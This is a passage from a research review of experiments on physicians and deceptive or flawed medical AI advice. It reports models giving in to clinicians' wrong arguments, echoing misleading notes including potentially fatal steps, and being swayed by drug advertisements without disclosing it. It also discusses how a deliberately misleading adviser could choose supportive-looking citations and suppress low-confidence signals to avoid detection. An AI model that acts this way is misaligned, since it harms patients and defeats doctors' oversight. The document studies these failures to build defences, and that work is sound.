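| | Drug works: "highly sensitive" | Drug works: "less sensitive" | Drug useless: "highly sensitive" | Drug useless: "less sensitive" |
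|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians treated the two types of patients differently and came away believing that the drug worked better in one of them. In the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. Their choices determined which outcomes they saw, and this helps to explain why the outcomes did not correct them. The next table shows roughly what a typical physician would have seen in each experiment:

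| Experiment and label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Drug works, "less sensitive" | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 15 |
| Drug useless, "highly sensitive" | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| Drug useless, "less sensitive" | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 21 |

When the drug worked, 20 of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 15 of the others, because the physician had given the drug to more of the first group. This difference seems to confirm the labels. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients, of whom 19 out of 27 recovered in the first group and 12 out of 17 in the second, or about 70% in each.

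When the drug was useless, the physician saw 16 "highly sensitive" patients take it and recover, twice as many as in the other group. Untreated patients recovered just as often, which was the evidence against the drug, but a physician who followed the label saw only about seven untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group.

In psychology, a causal illusion is the mistaken belief that one thing causes another. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, which reports similar experiments, explains that the illusion is common when people use a treatment often and patients often recover, as they do from illnesses that clear up by themselves. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, found that the more often people used a fictitious, useless medicine, the more likely they were to believe it worked.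 Likewise, in the second experiment, the physicians who gave the drug more often to either type of patient tended to rate it higher for that type.

The average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting those who would have recovered without treatment.

The physicians' trust in the system may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so they had no medical knowledge they could use to challenge the labels, and nobody told them whether anyone had tested the system. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the ratings should still have reflected the recoveries, which the physicians had seen for themselves. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in the group's earlier experiments, so medical training offered little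 protection here.

A sponsor could benefit from this without falsifying any outcomes. If its software labelled certain patients as likely to respond to its drug, doctors would prescribe the drug more often to those patients, see more of them recover, and conclude that the labels were good. An auditor could check the labels by comparing recovery rates among treated patients with different labels. In a real hospital, the auditor would also have to adjust for differences in how ill the patients were, which the experiment removed.

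### Comparing the three experiments

| | Barrit and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues | Vinas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 225 physicians with expertise in the field of the cases | 233 lay people | 223 physicians treating an invented disease |
| Hidden goal | Yes, in one of two conditions | Yes, for two of three advisers | No |
| Feedback on outcomes | None described | None during the decisions | After every patient |
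| Evidence of suspicion | Reports of anything unusual, including suspected steering | Unprompted comments | A question about the system's reliability, in the first experiment only |
| Main effect | Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49% | Preference for inferior options rose by up to 38 points | Physicians believed meaningless labels |

No experiment combined a hidden goal with feedback on outcomes, so it is unclear how long a deceptive medical adviser could go unnoticed once patients began to do badly. Results from Vinas and colleagues give reason to doubt that a doctor would notice quickly. In their first experiment, physicians rated how reliable the classification seemed at 3.65 out of 5 on average, which is above neutral. Their ratings did not predict how far they followed the labels.

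### How far the results apply to a hospital

Participants in all three experiments made decisions about people they would never meet. At a bedside, a physician can repeat an examination, order a test or ask the patient a question, and any of these could contradict the software. The 49% rate of harmful decisions might therefore be lower in a hospital, though having less time per patient could raise it. This objection applies most to the experiment by Vinas and colleagues because it deliberately removed everything a physician would normally know.

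*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, offers some reassurance. It compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. An automatic classifier could hardly tell them apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the chatbot was not designed to mislead, and a doctor could change one treatment decision without changing the general character of the notes.

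The experiments show that physicians failed to notice misleading advice. They cannot show how often this problem occurs in practice, because researchers told the models to mislead. If one consultation in 1,000 used a model as harmful as Barrit's misleading one, and the rest used one as good as the aligned version, the rate of harmful decisions would rise from 2% to about 2.05%. If a hospital used only the misleading model, its rate would be 49%.

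The physicians also had no colleagues to question their choices. In a hospital, a pharmacist might query a dose, or a senior doctor might disagree with a diagnosis. If these colleagues stopped half of the harmful decisions, about 25% of decisions would still be harmful. Colleagues who had consulted the same model would stop fewer.

Colleagues could improve detection more by sharing their doubts. About 26% of the physicians who made harmful decisions reported something unusual. If ten doctors using the same hostile system each reported something independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. A hospital that collected these reports and checked whether they pointed in the same direction might find a slant that no individual doctor had recognized. It would also receive reports about honest systems, so it would need a way to choose which reports to investigate.

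Barrit's physicians received no warning and had no particular reason to think the model might be designed to mislead them. This could have affected the number who suspected steering more than any other result. Doctors in most hospitals have no particular reason for suspicion either, so the experiment is realistic in this respect, but it doesn't show whether a warning would help.

### Trials of training and warnings

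*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from Pakistan, found that general training in the use of AI was not enough to protect physicians from erroneous advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

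Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

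A warning attached to each case seems to help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training a similar task, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for its recommendation in the current case. The researchers calculated the rating from the judgements of three language models from different families.

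The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or quite large. The trial did not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The light could protect against a dishonest vendor only if someone else supplied it, and it would still fail if all three models made the same mistake.

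Both of these trials concerned wrong answers, and a warning about errors may not prepare a doctor for advice designed to steer them towards a particular conclusion. The closest test of a warning about bias comes from outside medicine. More than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with an AI tool whose suggested sentence continuations favoured one side. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the writers' opinions moved towards that side without their noticing, and neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards prevented the shift. The study appeared in Science Advances (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

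A warning might be more useful in a clinic, because a doctor choosing a drug has more facts to check than a person forming an opinion about the death penalty. The older experiment on manipulated databases supports this, since a warning did improve detection in that experiment.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues for teaching people to use AI through practice with AI failures instead of lectures about them. It relies on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weak form of manipulation helps people resist a stronger one. In one field experiment it cites, 90-second YouTube videos showed about 5.4 million people examples of techniques such as false choices and scapegoating. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, at about five cents per view.

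That is encouraging, but the viewers identified techniques in short tests and did not have to resist advice over a long conversation. The physicians in Barrit's study might have passed a test on manipulation techniques and still accepted a plausible argument for the wrong treatment. A clinical version of the training could let doctors practise on a model that is secretly steering them, then show them where it succeeded.

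Software could instead deliver the warning during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) present interfaces for exposing manipulation by chat models. But research on computer security warnings has found that people get used to frequent warnings and stop paying attention to them. When deception is rare, most warnings a doctor sees will be false alarms, and the doctor may have learned to ignore them by the time a real one appears.

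Warnings can also make people reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical economics paper, considers an AI that slants its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can correct for the predictable part of the slant, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a system adds two points to every risk score can subtract them, but one who knows only that the score might be slanted doesn't know how much to subtract and may discount an unslanted score as well.

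An experiment on warnings would therefore need to include honest advisers. Suppose that warning physicians raised their rate of correct decisions with Barrit's hostile model from 25% to 45%, but lowered it with the aligned model from 83% to 82%. With a gain of 20 percentage points against a loss of one, the warning would improve decisions overall only if more than about one consultation in 21 were hostile. If deception is much rarer than that, a hospital would do better to save the warning for systems it already has some reason to suspect.

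## Experiments on how citations, explanations and reliability figures change what clinicians catch

Software can show a doctor information about each piece of advice, such as its sources, the reasons for it, or how often such advice is right. Developers often treat these displays as safeguards, but experiments only partly support their assumption that a doctor who can see the grounds for advice will notice when they are weak. Averaging results over right and wrong advice can hide how often doctors miss the wrong advice.

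### How average accuracy can rise while resistance falls

The adoption rate matters only when the doctor starts out wrong and the system is right, and the resistance rate only when it is the other way round. If *m* and *n* are the shares of all cases in these two groups, then

final accuracy = starting accuracy + *m* × adoption rate − *n* × (1 − resistance rate).

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients and gets 70 right. The software is right about 25 of the 30 patients the doctor gets wrong, and wrong about 10 of the 70 the doctor gets right. The hospital tries two versions of the screen:

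| Screen | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 40% | 90% | 10 | 1 | 79% |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 80% | 30% | 20 | 7 | 83% |

A hospital that compared only final accuracy would choose to show the explanation. But if an intruder made the software give wrong advice about every patient, doctors would have no correct advice to adopt. A doctor with 90% resistance to wrong advice would keep 63 of the 70 right answers, while one with 30% resistance would keep 21.

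Both rates require a known right answer, so they can't measure how doctors respond to an alert threshold of 130 when 140 is equally defensible. They also miss some of the ways advice can help. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that evaluations based on measures such as trust and reliance often don't show when software is useful to clinicians. In the sepsis experiment, for example, physicians who saw weak advice often chose a better treatment than the one recommended.

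### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, gives the ten most relevant passages to a language model, and displays the model's answer with the passages it cites. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

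Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate 64.6%, but both depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
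| Resisted CORA's incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw none. The groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% who kept their right answer runs from 17% to 53%, but chance does not easily explain a gap this wide. The table accounts for only 17 of the 23 lost answers. In the other six, the counts imply that CORA was also right, so those physicians apparently abandoned an answer that matched the software's.

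The comparison does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to give in. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages generously. They had been told to judge the passages separately from the answer, but that may not be easy. A physician who knew little about the disease might also misjudge a passage and lack the confidence to keep a right answer. No group saw the answers without citations. Some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about the question again.

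The physicians' ratings did help identify wrong answers. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the 154 questions where most of them saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the other 38. If a hospital had flagged those 38 answers, it would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and missed 11, while also flagging 25 correct answers.

Showing clinicians the cited passages would probably work less well against a dishonest vendor. CORA's search was not designed to mislead, yet its wrong answers often came with a passage that was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. A vendor could select such passages on purpose. The experiment also highlighted relevant sentences regardless of which answer the model had chosen, and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that their reputation would not affect the ratings. A vendor could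 highlight only the sentences that favoured its product and put a respected guideline's name above them. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even random citations increased people's trust in a model's answers.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues had already tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Their experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, included more than 450 clinicians, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. The clinicians read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. HealthDay (2023) reports that two of the nine came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

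A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Explanations did not prevent this loss, even though they highlighted irrelevant features the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). A dishonest vendor would be unlikely to provide explanations that expose its model's faults.

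Language models write explanations that are easier to read than highlighted areas of an X-ray, and this can make matters worse. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to each choose drugs for 15 written cases. GPT-4o supplied advice that was right 73.4% of the time, and the researchers randomly chose which students also saw its reasoning. Because of this random assignment, the study can show cause and effect, which the citation ratings could not.

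Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Average accuracy still rose by 3.3 points because the advice was usually right. Khanna and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning is based on the facts it is given, with no separate access to the truth, so its explanations are equally fluent whether the advice is right or wrong. The students still treated a good explanation as a sign of a good answer. When the explained advice was wrong, they changed their estimates as though such advice were right 79% of the time.

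Competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves fared worst, though a hospital might have hoped they would catch errors. With explanations, they gained 3.6 points when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, a net loss of about 0.7 points at the model's actual accuracy.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four displays. Nature Medicine published a version of the work in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 pictures showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The software was right about ten and wrong about two. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

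| Display | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures with the predicted diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the software was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they made people follow the software more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, the written explanation would be better than the prediction alone only when the software was right more than about 58% of the time. An owner who slants the advice for one group of patients could easily push the software's accuracy for that group below this level.

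People also accepted poor explanations. For one unusual but harmless mole, the model's explanation for its wrong prediction of melanoma cited the mole's uneven shape, a real warning sign that doctors use. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### Whether expertise protects doctors

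Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in each picture without a list of options. Wrong predictions had little effect on the physicians' accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

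However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions on average. If they were as accurate on those pictures as on the others, the experiment contained only about 44 cases, divided among four displays, in which a physician was right and the software was wrong. A resistance rate based on so few cases would be very uncertain, and a steady average is weak evidence about it.

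A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. The students relied more on the software whether it was right or wrong, and the difficulty of the pictures can't explain this. A dental trial had a similar result. In *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), students who saw visual marks on X-rays agreed more with the software's mistakes in certain difficult cases. Average accuracy among all 122 participants was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with visual marks and 84.4% with written recommendations, but the differences were not statistically significant.

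Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) describes a review in which experienced clinicians tended to gain less from AI, though not in every study. Barrit and colleagues found that experience gave no clear protection against an adversarial model. Knowledge probably helps doctors reject explanations that contradict what they know, but a deceiver can limit the deception to cases where even experts are uncertain.

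Some experiments favour explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone, and the improvement was unrelated to their experience. A smaller experiment, summarized in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found almost no extra benefit. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas behind each prediction. These figures average over right and wrong predictions, so they can't show whether explanations helped anyone reject bad advice.

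### Answering before seeing the advice

A hospital can also choose when the doctor sees the software's advice. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned members of the public and physicians either to make a diagnosis before seeing the software's prediction or to see the prediction first. Everyone then made a second decision with the same information. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders in either group.

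The researchers did classify more people as fully deferential when the prediction came first. Among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the share rose by 19 percentage points, a difference of roughly four people, since there were only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order.

The label "deferential" is also doubtful. It applied to any participant whose right answers all came on pictures the software also got right. A physician who ignored the software and diagnosed 11.5% of pictures correctly would have about a 70% to 80% chance of missing all two or three pictures the software got wrong, and would then be counted as deferential. The same flaw could partly explain the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate without help.

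Asking doctors to commit to an answer before seeing a tool's advice is still sensible, and Zewe's article recommends it, but it is not enough. The physicians in Chanda's study all did this with CORA, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a wrong one seemed to have support.

A stronger reason to record doctors' first answers is that they show how the software changes decisions. Suppose a hospital's records show that doctors changed 200 prescriptions after seeing the software's advice, 150 of them to one company's drug. The drug might be the best choice for those patients, so the hospital would need independent specialists to review a sample. Without the first answers, the hospital would have only the final prescriptions and could not tell which ones the software had influenced.

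### Accuracy figures for similar cases

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to decide which advice to doubt. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), an article for physicians, recommends showing how well the software did on past cases like the current one. It bases this on a study of 272 participants in which this information improved decisions but a statement of overall accuracy did not.

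*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which US adults who were not clinicians guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 guesses and learned after every one whether it was right. The software was correct on 32 of the 40. The researchers trained a second model to predict where the software would fail, then used it to group similar cases.

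| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The model's confidence score was therefore at least as useful as the similar-case figure, which is a little surprising given the article's title.

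The eight wrong predictions are more relevant to deception. The researchers chose four for which the confidence or similar-case figure was suitably low, and four for which it was misleadingly high. Seeing a low similar-case figure cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 45% compared with seeing the prediction alone, while seeing a high one raised them by about 88%. If 60% of people would otherwise follow the wrong prediction, the low figure would reduce that share to 45% and the high figure would raise it to 74%. Seeing a misleadingly high confidence score nearly tripled the odds.

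*Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this when the figure is compared with a prediction alone, because people followed such errors more often with the figure. The figure did somewhat less harm than a confidence score in those cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

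Adding probabilities can also make explanations of wrong advice more harmful. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others the model's two leading choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Explaining wrong advice lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 with the probabilities. The researchers think the explanation made students feel that the remaining uncertainty had been resolved.

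A similar-case figure would still be useful if the hospital calculated it from its own records. Suppose software advises on 1,000 patients, and a sponsor's drug is an option for 50 of them. The software is wrong about 30 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but it is right about only 40% of the patients who could be given the drug. A separate figure for those 50 would reveal the slant that the overall figure hides, provided that the hospital eventually learns the right answers and groups patients in a way that separates the 50 from the rest. If the vendor calculated the figure, it could choose groups that hid them.

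### Fabricated abstracts shown to acute-care physicians

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a survey published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false ones that the researchers had deliberately created, with plausible explanations.

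The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones. A physician's willingness to act therefore multiplied the odds that an abstract was accurate by 1.35 (the likelihood ratio). The 95% confidence interval, 0.98 to 1.85, includes 1, the ratio expected if physicians couldn't tell accurate abstracts from false ones. If 10% of abstracts were false, about 7.6% of those acted on by physicians who judged this well would still be false.

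The physicians gave the true and false abstracts similar ratings for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They were more willing to act on abstracts they rated as more accurate, precise and well structured, but those ratings had little to do with whether an abstract was true. The survey, with only 20 physicians and 80 ratings, is too small to measure precisely how well physicians can tell true abstracts from false ones. In practice, a doctor might also look up the underlying study before changing a patient's treatment. A reader who has only the abstract can check little besides whether it agrees with what they already know.

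### Displays that a dishonest vendor can't control

A display gives a doctor an independent check only if it could contradict the tool's advice and someone other than the vendor decides what it shows.

| Display | Could it contradict wrong advice? | Who decides what it contains? |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Seldom, because the model writes it to fit the answer | The vendor, through the model |
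| Heat map | Yes, if it reveals an irrelevant feature | The vendor |
| Similar images with the predicted diagnosis | Only if they look unlike the patient's image | The vendor |
| Cited passage | Yes, if the doctor reads it closely | The publisher writes it, but the software selects it |
| Overall accuracy | No, because it is the same for every patient | Whoever tests the software |
| Accuracy in similar cases | Yes, if it is low | The vendor or the hospital |
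| Doctor's own first answer | Yes | The doctor |

By this standard, the doctor's first answer and a hospital's own figure for similar cases are the best checks. A citation is a more independent check if the doctor opens the full guideline instead of reading only the passage the tool selected. That takes time, but citation-checking software could do some of the work, as long as it doesn't come from the tool's vendor.

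Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that common explanations, such as heat maps, don't let physicians verify a prediction. They propose a display based on retrieval instead. Whether such a display helps users catch errors depends partly on what it retrieves. Xu's participants saw only pictures that shared the predicted diagnosis, so a wrong prediction of melanoma came with pictures of melanoma. A fairer display would show the ten most similar pictures, whatever their diagnosis. If seven of them were harmless moles, the user would have a reason to doubt the prediction.

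### What would carry over to hostile advice

Most of these experiments tested software that made unintentional errors. In Chanda, Khanna, Xu and Behzad, nobody chose the software's citations or explanations to promote a wrong answer. Jabbour's biased models and the fabricated abstracts come closer to deception, but neither could argue with a doctor as Barrit's hostile model did.

Fluent explanations should also win people over when the advice is deceptive, because they did so whether or not the advice was right. The effect may well be stronger when someone designs the explanation to persuade. People also resisted advice less when its citations seemed to support it, and deception could reduce their resistance further, since a deceiver can look for the passages most likely to seem supportive.

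The benefits are less likely to carry over to deceptive software. A physician who found no support for CORA's answer had good reason to doubt it, because honest errors often came with poor citations. A low confidence score was useful because the model's uncertainty was somewhat related to its mistakes. A deceiver would try to keep poor citations and low confidence scores from exposing wrong answers, and could do so without making the software worse for patients the sponsor had no interest in.

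Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate some of these effects. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic, or with no passages. Adding a model that chooses its own misleading citations would make this a test of deception.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To estimate a resistance rate of about 65% to within five points, researchers would need roughly 350 decisions in which the physician was right and the advice wrong, or more if each physician contributed several. Only 48 of Chanda's 736 decisions were of that kind, so at that rate each display would require about 5,400 decisions. Making half of the advice wrong would reduce this to about 1,000, but physicians might notice how often the software failed and become more suspicious than they would be in a hospital.

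## Tests of what slants the advice of medical language models

A language model answers from everything in its input, and the doctor types only part of that. The input usually begins with instructions from the organization that runs the tool. The software may add guideline passages, notes from the patient's record or an advertisement. Doctors often include their own opinion in the question. In 2026 several groups changed one of these parts, kept the facts of the case the same, and measured the effect on the advice.

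### A labelled drug advertisement

In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, placed a drug advertisement directly before the description of a patient. They gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without an advertisement, and analysed 258,559 responses (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The advertisements were real and clearly labelled. In the main experiment, the models chose among four drugs, and the advertisement described one of them without asking the model to recommend it (Jeannot, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*).

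The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. If the advertisement never turned a model against the drug, about a quarter of the recommendations for the drug in responses with the advertisement were due to it. A doctor reading one answer can't tell whether the advertisement caused the recommendation. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it when the advertisement was added. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

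The favoured drug was generally not medically worse. Most shifts were between acceptable treatments, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly unsuitable drugs. This is reassuring for patient safety, but it means that comparing the answers with a clinical guideline would reveal little. Adoption and resistance rates would not help either, because they require a single right answer. The researchers did not measure costs, so they would count a shift from a cheap drug to an expensive one as harmless.

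The models' responses seldom disclosed the advertisement's influence. In a subset written in free text, 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. Part of that gap is expected because anyone defending a drug will list its merits, but an auditor with an advertisement's text could still search for its wording in a tool's answers.

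The effect varied widely between models. According to Jeannot, the advertisement increased how often models chose the promoted drug by more than 20 percentage points for all three of Google's Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Anthropic models tested. A hospital can therefore learn little from the average increase of 12.6 points about the model in its own product.

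The 35% rate without an advertisement may not be neutral. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in Nature Health in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from real prescribing and, in a simulation, raised costs substantially. Comparing the models with one another would not reveal a preference that all five share.

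### A doctor's opinion that comes back as a second opinion

Suppose a doctor tells a model that a patient probably has pneumonia or heart failure, then asks the model for its own list of possible diagnoses. If both appear on the list, the doctor may take this as independent support. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much of this agreement comes from the model repeating what the doctor suggested.

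Researchers tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran some models at several settings for how long the model reasons before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version answered each case 20 times under three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and the case with misleading notes. To make the misleading notes, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. Whenever notes were present, the researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

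The models still echoed the notes. At least three of the expert's diagnoses appeared in 65.8% of answers when the model worked alone and in 93.5% after it saw the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on notes that 28 real clinicians had written about six other cases, and the overlap rose even more.

With the expert's notes, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list more often in all 21 versions, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain is copying, because the notes contained the answer. The misleading notes lowered the figure by an average of 5.4 points, a statistically significant drop in 14 versions. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The test was fairly mild, because the misleading notes only left out the correct diagnosis and included no arguments against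 it.

Clinicians had rated 246 of the misleading next steps for potential harm, and the published percentages imply that 27 of them could have led to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 21 of those 27 in at least one of its 20 answers, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its higher reasoning setting, repeated three. Models may have proposed a few of these steps without prompting from the notes. Lopez and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps a step only if it appears in more than half of the 20 answers. On average across the versions, the filter cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. For GPT-4o, it cut the number of potentially fatal steps from 21 to eight, which is still almost 30% of the 27.

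### What a model's agreement is worth

The same researchers then had a simulated clinician argue with the model. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. The last column of this table is a calculation from their results that assumes the doctor and the model disagree, one of them is right, and each is right equally often.

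| Model | Gives in when the doctor is right | Gives in when the doctor is wrong | Chance that the doctor is right if the model gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |

GPT-4o's agreement is almost no evidence that a doctor is right, because it would have agreed either way. Agreement from GPT-5 with extra reasoning is better evidence, but the model rejects nearly three-quarters of correct arguments. Its refusal is weak evidence that the doctor is wrong, because the doctor would still be right in 44% of those cases. A refusal from the version that reasons less is stronger evidence, because the doctor would be right in only 20% of those cases. A doctor would have to know which version the hospital bought and which setting it uses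 to interpret either response.

Careful wording does not reliably stop models from giving up a correct diagnosis. GPT-5 without extra reasoning did so in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong answer and in 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up the correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 73.9% when the clinician did not. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they did not test this.

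They recommend asking models that agree easily for a diagnosis before giving them the doctor's. The software can still record the doctor's first answer, as long as it doesn't pass that answer to the model.

### Wrong suggestions without any argument

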